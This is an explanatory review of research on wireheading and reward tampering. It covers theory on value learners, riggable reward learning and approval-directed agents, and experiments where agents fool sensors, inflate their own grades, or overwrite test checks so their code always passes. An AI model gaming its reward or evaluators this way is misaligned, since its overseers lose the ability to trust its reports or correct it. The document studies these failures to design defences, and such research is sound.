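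These figures are for deceptive answers, not tampered measurements. Even a probe that caught 86.7% of tampering plans would be a weak safeguard if an agent searched for plans that passed it. If the agent considered twenty plans and the probe's errors were independent, there would be a 94% chance that at least one passed. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) also showed that training can produce a model that evades the paper's own method for reading hidden knowledge.

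## When the reward function must be learned from people

The designers of the SmartVault train its reporter before they rely on its answers. In other designs, an agent keeps learning its reward function from people while it works. People can correct a mistaken goal when they notice its effects, but the agent's actions can influence what people tell it, and some goals are easier to achieve than others.

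### Dewey's value learner

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* proposes a "value learner" for cases in which the designers don't know the utility function. They supply a set of candidate functions and a rule, P(U | *h*), that gives the probability of each candidate U after a complete history *h*. The agent then chooses the plan *p* that maximises

Σₕ P(*h* | *h*₀, *p*) · Σ_U P(U | *h*) · U(*h*).

The inner sum adds up every candidate's score for a history, weighting each score by the probability that the candidate would have at the end of that history.

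An online critique of the design, *Value learners & wireheading*, uses a sandwich-delivery drone to explain why the agent needs these later probabilities. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at work. One candidate function rewards delivery to the home, and the other rewards delivery to the workplace. Suppose a delivery to the right place is worth 1, and finding out where the customer is subtracts 0.1 from the score. If the drone scored its plans with its present probabilities, flying to either place would be worth 0.5. Finding out first would be worth only 0.4, because a delivery to the right place would still count for half. With the later probabilities, finding out first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the drone does it.

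A value learner therefore can't fix its probabilities before it plans, as current-function evaluation fixes the reward function, without losing its reason to learn.

*Value learners & wireheading* also points out that the inner sum depends only on *h*, so it is a single utility function over histories. A value learner is therefore a kind of observation-utility agent, and it gains nothing by rewriting the code that holds its candidate utility functions or its rule for weighting them. It may still gain by causing a history that leads the rule to give more weight to a candidate that is easy to satisfy.

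### When steering the evidence pays

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal the parent names. The child will earn a reward of 10 if the goal is to become a banker, but only 1 if it is to become a doctor, because that goal is harder. The choice of parent may matter, depending on the answers the child expects.

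| What the child expects | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

The child gains by steering the evidence only when it can predict that the parents will disagree. It then asks the mother, even though it already knows her answer and learns nothing from it. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's actions can change the average reward function it expects to end up with, and "unriggable" if they can't.

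Dewey noted that if the probabilities over utility functions are well-behaved, an agent can't deliberately raise the probability of one of them. This holds for ordinary evidence, where someone who gives "banker" a 50% chance before asking should expect, on average, to give it 50% afterwards. The child's rule breaks this requirement when the answers are predictable, because it counts an answer only once a parent has given it.

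A riggable process can lead an agent to do worse by every goal it is considering. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both the banker and doctor functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. But the banker function gives 10 for asking the father and 9 for asking the mother, and the doctor function gives 1 for asking the father and 0 for asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does worse by every goal in this way. They also prove that any riggable process would lead an agent to do so after some relabelling of its reward functions.

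The agent may also avoid learning. In a small grid world based on the example, the agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each move costs 0.1. The agent gives each goal half the weight until it asks a parent. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knows this. It avoids them and takes the money, for a score of 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9. It earns −0.1 by the goal that both parents would have named.

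Even an unriggable process can go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its reward function rewards a win by its own colour. Before the toss, the agent can invert the function so that it rewards a win by the opponent. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the function will reward a win for white, so the process is unriggable. But the agent prefers to invert the function, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

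Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A learning process is "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, since either parent reveals the same fact. It is influenceable if they answer independently, because whenever they would disagree, the child's goal depends on whom it asks. In a comment on Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Ryan Carey compares an unriggable process to a treatment whose average effect is zero, and an uninfluenceable one to a treatment that has no effect on any individual.

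### The hard problem of wireheading

The parents in the example always give a definite answer, and the child can influence only which one it hears. An agent that learns from real people might also deceive or pressure them. Demski's "hard problem of wireheading" is how to make an agent satisfy such people without giving it a reason to make them easier to satisfy.

Demski doubts that uncertainty about the utility function, as in Dewey's value learner, is enough to solve this. According to *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the designers still have to define how much a person likes a plan, and an agent can usually manipulate whatever they choose as the definition. *Value learners & wireheading* proposes testing such designs by asking whether the agent would expect to gain from pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. Even a system that only flags pictures of the digit 9 could fail this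 test if it judges its plans by the utility function that people will teach it later.

Demski also describes an agent that gains influence over a goal that exists only as a hypothetical. Designers build an AI to do whatever an ideal human society would decide after deliberating under ideal conditions. The AI can't fully simulate this society, so it is uncertain about its own utility function and has to estimate it by reasoning.

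Suppose the AI works out that the ideal society would discover its own purpose, which is to make decisions about the real world. To understand that world, the society would simulate it, including an exact copy of the AI. Suppose also that the copy could break out of the simulation and take control of the society's deliberations. Because the copy reasons exactly as the AI does, if the AI decides to seize control in such situations, the copy does too. The copy would then make the society choose whatever goal is easiest to satisfy, and the AI would have changed its own goal without touching any physical device.

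Designers could try to define the ideal society so that it never builds such copies, but Demski would prefer the AI's good behaviour not to depend on assumptions about what people do. Demski suggests that the AI should instead ignore how its choices influence its estimate of its utility function, and consider only their effects on the real world. This resembles causal decision theory, in which an agent counts only what its actions cause, though Demski warns that the comparison probably oversimplifies. Observation-utility agents solve the easy problem of wireheading with a single change of objective, but Demski doesn't know of a similar change that solves the hard problem.

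### Ruling out actions that bias the evidence

In Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, the agent uses its reward signal as evidence about an unknown utility function. A person or program observes the state and sends the state's true utility as a reward, but the agent may have tampered with the sensor that receives it.

Treating reward as evidence doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. If the agent receives reward *r* in state *s*, it rules out every utility function that gives *s* any other value. The remaining functions all give *s* the value *r*, so the agent's expected utility is *r*. It therefore ranks its actions exactly as a reward maximiser would.

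Everitt and Hutter remove the incentive by restricting the agent's actions. The agent makes two predictions about each state. B(*r* | *s*) is the probability that it will observe reward *r*, taking any tampering into account. C(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the state's true utility is *r*, according to the agent's beliefs about utility functions. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree for every reward in every state the action might lead to.

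Suppose a chess program assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that values a loss at −1, and 1/3 to one that values a loss at 1. Both functions value a neutral position at 0.

| Action | Reward the program expects to observe | Value without the restriction | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a neutral position | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Lose with a working sensor | −1 with probability 2/3, 1 with probability 1/3 | −1/3 | yes |
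| Lose with the sensor stuck at 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

Without the restriction, the program loses on purpose and jams the sensor, because a reward of 1 after a loss would lead it to conclude that losing is good. The restriction rules this out because the program assigns probability 1 to the jammed sensor showing 1, but only 1/3 to a loss really being worth 1. Its best remaining action is to reach the neutral position.

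The restriction ensures that the agent's beliefs about utility after an action will, on average, equal its beliefs before the action. Everitt and Hutter adapted this principle from Armstrong (2015), *Motivated Value Selection*, which analyses when value-learning agents have a reason to choose which values they learn. Everitt and Hutter compare the principle to looking for milk in a fridge, where a person learns whether there is milk by seeing inside, not by deciding to look. Similarly, the agent can learn from its rewards, but it can't plan to learn a particular answer. Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this restriction, the agent values each action by its present beliefs about utility and the state it expects, so the observed reward isn't part of the calculation.

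The designers don't need to list the ways of tampering or work out from the agent's internal state whether a sensor still works. In a test with 20 states and ten possible utility functions, a reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restriction left the other agent only untampered states to choose from.

The method assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor works properly, and that at least one allowed action exists. How to guarantee the agreement is an open question. In the experiment, the researchers derived C from B using two states they knew to be untampered. The proof also covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The restriction doesn't exclude all tampering, since a sensor stuck at 0 satisfies it in the neutral position, where the reward would be 0 anyway. Everitt and Hutter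 expect accidental tampering to be rare, because tampering usually takes deliberate effort.

### Feedback about states the agent is not in

An agent may not know which of its rewards are false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this problem by giving each state a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, which differ in "corrupt" states. For example, a household robot may discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

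If there is no limit on how rewards can be corrupted, the agent can't learn anything about the true rewards from the observed ones. For every world, there is another in which each true reward is 1 minus the original, but different corruption makes the observed rewards the same. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns a total true reward of 70 over 100 steps in one, it earns 30 in the other.

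Everitt, Krakovna and their co-authors prove that an agent designed to maximize only true reward, using observed reward as evidence of it, can still settle permanently in a corrupt state with nearly the lowest true reward. This can happen even when at most two states are corrupt and good states are common, because the agent has no way to find out which of the high observed rewards is false.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only when it is in that state, so it never gets evidence that the reward it observes in the shower is wrong. The paper proposes "decoupled" feedback, which also gives the agent information about states it is not in. For example, a supervisor could occasionally evaluate a situation carefully, or the agent could learn from people's actions or from stories about what people value.

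Suppose the robot can be in the hall or the shower, each true reward is 0 or 1, and at most one of the two states is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, it observes 0 in the hall and 1 in the shower. These observations could be correct, but the true rewards could also both be 0, with the shower corrupt, or both be 1, with the hall corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the robot receives a report on both states wherever it is. If the reports in both places say that the hall is worth 0 and the shower 1, they must be true, because they could only be false if both states were corrupt.

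More generally, suppose at most *q* states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a state the designers know to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. With *q* = 2, five reports are enough, because at least three of them must be correct.

The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on which state the report describes. This is plausible for a faulty sensor. But if a supervisor always misjudges the shower, or every story has the same bias, all five reports could contain the same mistake. An agent that took control of the channel could also receive false reports everywhere it went, so no small *q* would be correct.

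When better feedback isn't available, the paper suggests having the agent choose at random among states with high observed rewards instead of always choosing the highest. This helps if genuinely good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

### Learning that the agent cannot influence

The counterfactual method of Armstrong and colleagues makes any learning process uninfluenceable. They explain it with an envelope. If designers tell an agent to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't affect its goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. Under the counterfactual method, the goal is whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour if the designers had never turned the agent on. The agent could still write a message, but it would learn nothing about its goal from doing so.

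To apply the method, designers choose a default policy and have the agent pursue the reward function it would have learned by following that policy. In the career grid world, the default is to walk to the mother, so the right goal is whatever she would say. When the agent knows she would say "banker", the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and earns 9.9. An agent with the original learning process earns 9.5 because it first walks to the mother, even though it could already predict her answer.

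When the parents answer independently, the original agent asks the father, who is closer, and expects to earn 5.2. It earns only 2.45 on average when its reward is measured by what the mother would have said, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the designers must settle a great deal in advance. A learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. The designers may also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for the agent to identify what they refer to in the world, which is as hard as defining a bridge or a diamond.

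In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to analyse two kinds of uninfluenceable learning. Armstrong shows that their framework and the one in "Pitfalls of learning a reward function online" can be translated into each other.

In "direct learning", the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, which is fixed but unknown, and treats whatever the user provides as data about that function. By Claim 8, the only reason the agent can have to influence this data is to make it more informative about the intended function. The claim relies on the earlier assumptions about privacy, state and information, applied to this data rather than to the agent's reward function.

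Direct learning requires a formula for how likely the user is to provide each piece of data under each possible intended reward function. The agent can't learn this formula from experience, because it never observes the intended reward, so the designers have to supply it. They could assume that users act more or less rationally to get what they want, but that assumption doesn't describe data that the agent has tampered with. If a robot frightened its user into asking for rocks, the formula might count the request as evidence that the user wanted rocks. With a wrong formula, the agent might also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

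The other kind is the counterfactual method. By Claim 9, the agent's only possible reason to influence its actual reward function is to learn more about what the function would have been under the default policy. This claim uses the same assumptions as the guarantee for TI-considering agents. Designers don't have to supply a formula for the user's behaviour, because the agent can learn how people update the reward function and predict what they would have done under the default policy. This works only if people would respond the same way under the default policy as they do in the actual situation.

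The counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that people would not have made under the default policy. Suppose a robot breaks a vase, and its user then changes the reward function to penalise broken vases. If the robot would not have broken the vase under the default policy, the user would have had no reason to change the reward function, so the robot may ignore the change.

Under both claims, the agent may still have a reason to seek information, and seeking it can itself be harmful. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. But an agent uncertain about its goal can also plan for several possible reward functions. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, it would have a reason not to push a diamond into a corner if the user might later want it.

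Everitt and colleagues suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with the TI-ignoring design, so that the agent has no reason to stop people from replacing its learning process. If that process caused problems, people could switch to one that always returned the current reward function.

### Approval for single actions

The researcher Paul Christiano proposed having people judge an agent's actions before it takes them. An approval-directed agent takes the action that a person would most approve of, instead of planning to receive as much approval as possible later. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes how the ratings can be hypothetical, so the agent may ask what the person would say given a long time, powerful computers and many assistants. If the agent makes billions of small decisions each second and the person can think about each one in depth, the combined system could be much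 smarter than the person. The agent could also help design a better overseer for its successor.

Arbital argues that such agents would be robust to certain errors. An agent needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed.

Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, defends the basic idea of approval-directed agents but rejects iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's method for building them. Following Demski, Byrnes compares them to observation-utility agents. Both use an evaluator as it is now, before the agent can change it.

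| Evaluator | If the agent maximises its later output | If it judges the plan now |
|---|---|---|
| Utility function | The agent edits the function | The unedited function gives the edit a low score |
| Person | The agent deceives or brainwashes the person | The person, not yet deceived, rejects the plan |

A person can't inspect every plan. Byrnes notes that even one human considers several plans per second, or millions a year, and a person might not understand an AI's plans. The agent would need a learned substitute for the person, and *Stable Pointers to Value II* asks how designers could trust it. If the agent searches for actions that score well, it may find ones that the substitute scores too highly, as the Atari agents did with their frozen reward model.

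Approval-directed agents may also be less capable than agents that plan ahead, because the evaluator's knowledge limits them. If an AI considers a nanotechnology idea that its supervisor has never heard of, an accurate imitation of the supervisor can't tell whether the idea is any good. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested rewarding the AI for explaining its ideas until the simulated supervisor understood them.

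Byrnes's main evidence that the approach can work is human pride. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and takes pride in being honest too. Alex wants Hugh's approval, but doesn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. The trick might impress Hugh if it worked, but while planning it, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled. Byrnes attributes the pleasure of such pride to an innate drive, and concludes that approval-directed motivation is compatible with powerful general intelligence.

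The example shows at most that such a motive can influence decisions, and Byrnes accepts that other considerations may outweigh it. A commenter suggested that Alex might instead hold back because Hugh would become hostile if he discovered the trick. That motive would disappear if Alex were sure of never being caught. In reply to similar doubts, Byrnes says that some people act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out.

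Another commenter objected that if the approval Alex imagines differs from what is good, nothing will correct it. Alex gains nothing by deceiving the real Hugh because the imagined approval doesn't depend on him, but for the same reason, the real Hugh's objections may have no effect. A designer could update the imagined overseer with a real person's feedback, but then the agent's actions could again influence what it learns. Byrnes says the post contains no plan for aligning AI, and he leaves open whether the human example can lead to one.

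## Whether the analysis holds for trained agents, and what experiments show

The reward maximiser and the observation-utility agent both plan towards an objective that their designers wrote down. Most agents today instead get their behaviour from training, in which a learning algorithm scores what a neural network does and adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The finished network has no line of code that specifies its goal, so an analysis of ideal planners may not apply to it.

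### What reward does during training

The researcher Alex Turner made this objection in *Reward is not the optimization target*. It mainly concerns algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE, which strengthen whatever computations came before a reward and do not plan with a model of the world.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations active in the network at the time, which concern rubbish, bins and arm movements. If the robot later learns that the button produces the rewards, Turner sees no reason to expect it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened any thought of doing so. The robot may even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press it more often and put less rubbish in the bin. A realistic agent keeps its utility function for the same reason.

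Turner accepts that AIXI would take control of its reward, but doubts that trained agents come to resemble AIXI as they improve. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the best policy for its reward, but only if the agent explores thoroughly. A real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

Training selects for behaviour that earns reward, but Turner points out that it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly pursue other things.

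The objection undermines Dewey's premise that reinforcement learners by definition act to maximise the reward they observe. In an online discussion with Turner, Demski agreed that this premise is a false explanation of wireheading. But a trained agent may still not have the goal its designers intended. In the diamond robot's training, images of diamonds accompany reward at least as reliably as diamonds do, so the robot could learn to seek the images instead.

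### Feedback that cannot rule out a mistake

Demski's own explanation is that no feedback can penalise a system for modelling the feedback process itself. If training rewards the diamond robot for each diamond on camera, a network that pursues diamonds on camera earns at least as much as one that pursues diamonds in the box, so the rewards never count against the first network. Cohen and colleagues apply a similar argument to agents that infer their goal from rewards.

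Turner replied that designers can choose when to give rewards as well as what to reward. If the robot comes to value diamonds before it knows anything about its training, it will already be earning its rewards by fetching diamonds, and later updates might do almost nothing to make it interested in the training process. In an extreme case, such a robot could discover the training process and set its own learning rate to zero, so that no later feedback could change it. Turner also doubts that networks choose between hypotheses about where reward comes from.

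Demski disagreed, with low confidence. Some theory of deep networks suggests that a training example pushes a network in much the same direction whether it comes early or late in training. If so, the order of training would matter little, as if all the candidate goals were present from the start. Demski thought this might be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning. Turner thought the argument was too broad, since it would also seem to apply to the robot that had switched off its own learning.

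Demski accepted that designers might avoid some failures by fixing certain values early, before the system can model its own training, but had trouble imagining powerful methods to do this. In 2025 Turner qualified the original objection, acknowledging that language models learn about reward from human text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

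### A value function that reward keeps editing

Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* considers trained agents that do plan. Such an agent learns a model of the world and a value function, which estimates how much reward a situation will lead to. It chooses the plans its value function rates highest. Unlike Demski's robot, it can't use the real reward function to score an imagined future, and it learns about that function only from the rewards it receives.

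Byrnes compares the learning process to a demon that edits the agent's desires. If the agent values an event at 10 points and then receives −5, the process lowers the value of whatever the agent had in mind at the time. Between edits, the agent judges every plan, including a plan to seize the reward button, with its current value function. In this respect it resembles an observation-utility agent, and it has no automatic reason to wirehead.

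The agent might still learn to want reward for its own sake. Byrnes expects any such desire to be weak and one among many. One reason is that credit goes mainly to whatever comes just before an unexpected reward, and the reward signal itself arrives too late for that. Also, once the agent can predict a reward, the reward no longer surprises it, so the learning process stops making changes and whatever first predicted the reward well keeps its credit. Similarly, a child who loves sweets doesn't start to crave certain nerve signals after learning that they accompany sweets.

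The last influence is less reassuring, because learning may favour predictors that are simple functions of sensory input over those that require abstract understanding. A robot that learned this way might value images of diamonds instead of actual diamonds.

*Reward button alignment*, also by Byrnes, adds that an agent needs a few "hits" from the button before it wants more, just as people become addicted by taking a drug, not by hearing about it. AIXI, by contrast, would try to get the button pressed as soon as it predicted the result.

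Byrnes doesn't recommend the design. He expects that the agent would, by default, sabotage the demon to keep its present desires, just as a TI-considering agent protects its reward function. Demski found the picture reasonable, but repeated that it is hard to provide evidence that rules out the wireheading interpretation.

### Planners in a grid world

Majha and colleagues ran an early test in 2019 with agents that planned using Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures up to a fixed horizon and picks the action that leads to the most reward. The agents moved around grids 7 to 20 tiles wide, looking for dispensers that sometimes gave a reward.

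Each grid also had a blue tile that altered one link between the world and the reward. Depending on the version, the tile set the reward signal to its maximum, made the reward function give every state the maximum reward, replaced the agent's observations with images of dispensers, or changed the function that produced the observations. These are four of the paper's six points of attack, and the simulations left out the two that target beliefs.

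The agents took all four opportunities. Limited computing power sometimes made them miss the tile, but they used it consistently once the horizon was long enough. The paper gives example runs but no success rates.

The designers had programmed these agents to maximise reward, so the result supports the theory of planners but doesn't resolve Turner's objection. Current-function evaluation would not have removed the incentive to use the tile in the two versions with false observations, for the same reason that it doesn't rule out FAKE.

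### Agents that learned to fool a sensor

Trained agents can also learn to fool a sensor without planning to. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the future reward of each action. The agent cleaned a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The reward came from a sensor that counted the cells that didn't look dirty, up to 24.

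After 500 episodes the agent scored 23 on the sensor and had put no dirt in the bin. Osei then penalised it for covering dirt and for ending an episode with undelivered dirt. The retrained agent also scored 23, but delivered two of the four units and covered none. Its remaining penalty shows that it was still carrying a third unit when the episode ended.

In this grid world, the rise in the sensor count should equal the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised acts. The penalty therefore measures the sensor's error exactly, but only because Osei knew every way to make a cell look clean. The equation would no longer hold if there were a third trick, just as a rule against taping pictures to the lens does not stop MIRROR.

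The evidence is also limited, because Osei used one fixed layout and compared one final run of each agent. The second agent trained for 800 episodes and took half of each training batch from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not explain the whole improvement. A sensor score of 23 means that the first agent had dealt with three dirty cells, but the published totals account for only two.

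*MONA* (2025) tests a remedy related to approval-directed agents. During training, the agent optimises only over a short horizon, and its reward includes approval from an overseer that considers long-term effects. In Camera Dropbox, one of the paper's environments, the agent is meant to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. If it first blocks the camera with another box, it avoids a penalty and can score twice.

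*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports how often agents trained with PPO cheated, based on the original project's published data. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. *MONA* also used value iteration, which calculates the best action for every state from the rules of the environment.

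The result depends on the overseer. In *MONA*, agents trained with very noisy approval cheated more than agents trained with no approval, although the agents without approval needed a longer horizon to learn the task. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. The best version produced no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have learned too little either to cheat or to do the task as intended.

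### Agents that can reset their own needs

In the experiments with sensors, the environment computed the reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested a reward that depended partly on the agent's own internal state. In the main task, DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent was rewarded for reaching the goal and for satisfying three "needs": seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors.

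Each need *h* starts at 0.5 and lies between 0 and 1. The total drive *D* is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The reward at each step is the fall in *D*. Over *T* steps these rewards add up to

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*D*₍T₋₁₎ − *D*ₜ) = *D*₀ − *D*ₜ ≤ 0.75, where *D*ₜ is the final drive.

Metoyer then let some agents take an action that set all the needs to zero. Metoyer classifies this as RF-input tampering because it changes the reward function's input. The agents learned by PPO and did not plan.

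Training produced an agent that reliably solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it. In a second task with a key and a locked door, it did so in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and all 20 without it.

The trained agents earned too little reward for this to be the behaviour that the theory predicts for a reward maximiser, though it looks similar. They earned about 0.7. An agent can earn at most 0.75 without solving the task, but one that solved it and also reset its needs once or twice would earn at least 1.46 on every DoorKey layout that Metoyer checked. The trained agents chose their actions almost at random, and used the reset on between 6% and 27% of steps, compared with 14% for a completely random agent. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, which is safer than saying that it learned to tamper.

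Another of Metoyer's results fits Turner's view that training builds habits. When needs grew back quickly, most agents without a reset action learned to pick up and drop the key repeatedly. In the fastest-growing condition, these agents averaged a discounted return of −0.94, while the best solution to the task earned at least 0.97. Reward had shaped a habit that was a poor way to get reward. The habit depended on the training settings and didn't persist in the second task.

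A small price on the reset action was enough to restore learning in DoorKey.

| Cost of each reset | Runs that solved DoorKey |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Demski objected that an agent would look for ways around penalties. This experiment couldn't test that, because the agent had only one way to tamper and Metoyer knew what it was.

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) asked whether an automatic search would find a safer set of needs. The search varied twelve numbers that controlled how much each need mattered and how quickly it returned. It favoured the rewards that best helped agents learn two training tasks. No agent had a reset action during the search.

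With the reward that won the search, agents solved DoorKey in 20 of 20 runs. When Metoyer retrained them with a free reset action, they solved it in 4 of 20. Their average success rate over training fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% that other agents reached with the task reward alone. The search had selected a reward that worked in environments without the exploit. Metoyer's tampering test covered only one reward found by search, in one task.

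### Language models that grade themselves

A language model that grades its own work can have even more direct control over its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* describes training Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries. In one condition, the model wrote an answer and then a grade between 0 and 1, which became its reward. In another, it still wrote a grade, but its reward came from an external measure of its answer. In a control condition, it wrote no grade.

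Training used REINFORCE for 500 rounds, with no separate planning step. On summaries, the reward Llama gave itself rose to about 0.95, while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition.

Only part of this inflation came from the model's control of its reward. The average grade for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on reward, so control of the reward added about 0.37. Accuracy for summaries was measured with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, so a sound summary in different words can score low. For film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation was only about 0.20 even when the model controlled its reward.

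Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75% of the answers right, so tampering didn't always replace doing the task. The experiment shows that reinforcement alone can lead to tampering when tampering is as easy as writing a higher number. It doesn't show whether the models had come to aim at reward or had only acquired a habit of writing high grades. According to the paper, larger models might resist inflation or exploit it more subtly.

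*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gave models write access to the program that tested their code, to create a clean test case. During reinforcement learning, the models replaced the program's checks with print statements so that their code always passed, which is reward-function tampering in the strict sense.

To study whether such behaviour can appear without direct training, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), some models then rewrote their own reward function in a new setting without being trained to. This happened less than 1% of the time, but neither retraining the models not to game the tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. The main limitation, according to the review, is that the series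 of tasks was artificial, so ordinary training may not produce the same behaviour.

This result counts against the strongest reading of Turner's objection. The models had no earlier rewards for that act, so habits learned from simpler forms of gaming must have carried over. The result doesn't show that reward had become their main goal, and the low rate suggests it usually hadn't.

### A learner that checks its own updates

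Experiments so far either leave the agent exposed to tampering or change its training from outside. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built the idea behind current-function evaluation into a trained agent. The agent treats each new experience as a possible change to itself, and checks whether learning from it would lead to behaviour that it currently rates as worse.

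In one grid world, the agent should move a box upwards, but pressing a tile at the bottom gives an undeserved reward of 5. The first time this happens, the reward differs from what the agent's learned reward model predicts, which triggers a check:

1. The agent makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It simulates how each copy would behave.
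3. It scores both copies with its present reward model and value function.
4. It discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower.

The copy that learned from the tile moves the box down to press the tile again. The current reward model gives this behaviour a low score, so the agent never learns it.

This learner resembles the realistic agent, except that it doesn't need to know in advance how a change will affect it. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2016 that future work should let agents learn these effects instead of assuming they already know them. Training two copies is a practical way to estimate the effects.

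Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the agent's estimates of true performance are never wrong by more than ε, the check rejects every experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε and accepts every one that would raise it by at least 2ε. This guarantee is limited because ε could be large.

The experiments tested the method in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. Ordinary learners exploited the false rewards, while learners with the check performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. One task was a version of Everitt and colleagues' rocks-and-diamonds world, in which a switch changed the reward for a rock from −1 to 10.

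In another grid world, an agent waters tomatoes and can step into a bucket that makes every tile look like a watered tomato. The bucket is a simple delusion box. The check prevented tampering only when the researchers gave the agent a model that tracked the real tomatoes. Opryshko and colleagues compare this agent to a person in virtual reality who still knows where they are. The result is consistent with Hibbard's argument for scoring a model of the world instead of observations.

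The method also depends on the agent starting with a good goal, so its first experiences must contain no cheating. In the box-moving world, 300 steps of cheating-free training were enough for every run to succeed, but the check was useless without any such training. If a boat-racing agent had already learned to value stray points, the check would not stop it from circling to collect them. The researchers warn that a poor initial reward model can entrench bad preferences, a drawback of stable goals that the theory predicts.

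Freezing the first reward model and removing the check, a simpler method, often worked too. Agents trained this way matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. But where the frozen model contained errors, performance collapsed. In one run, the agent's predicted return rose far above any return it could have earned.

### Designs that remain untested

The experiments differ in how closely they match the designs in the theory.

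| Experiment | What the agent could alter | Where the reward was computed | How the agent chose actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majha and colleagues | signal, reward function, observations or observation function | simulated environment | planning |
| Osei | what the sensor detected | environment | reinforced, no planning |
| *MONA* | camera's view | environment, plus overseer's approval | planning in one version, reinforced in another |
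| Metoyer, hand-designed needs | needs read by the reward function | from the agent's needs, plus a task reward | reinforced, no planning |
| Metoyer, searched needs | needs read by the reward function | from the agent's needs, plus a task reward | reinforced, no planning |
| *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* | its own grade | model's own output | reinforced, no separate planning |
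| *From Rebound to Remedy* | code of the tests | evaluator that the model could edit | reinforced |
| Opryshko and colleagues | rewards or observations, depending on the task | environment, with a learned reward model for checks | reinforced, with forecasts used only to check updates |

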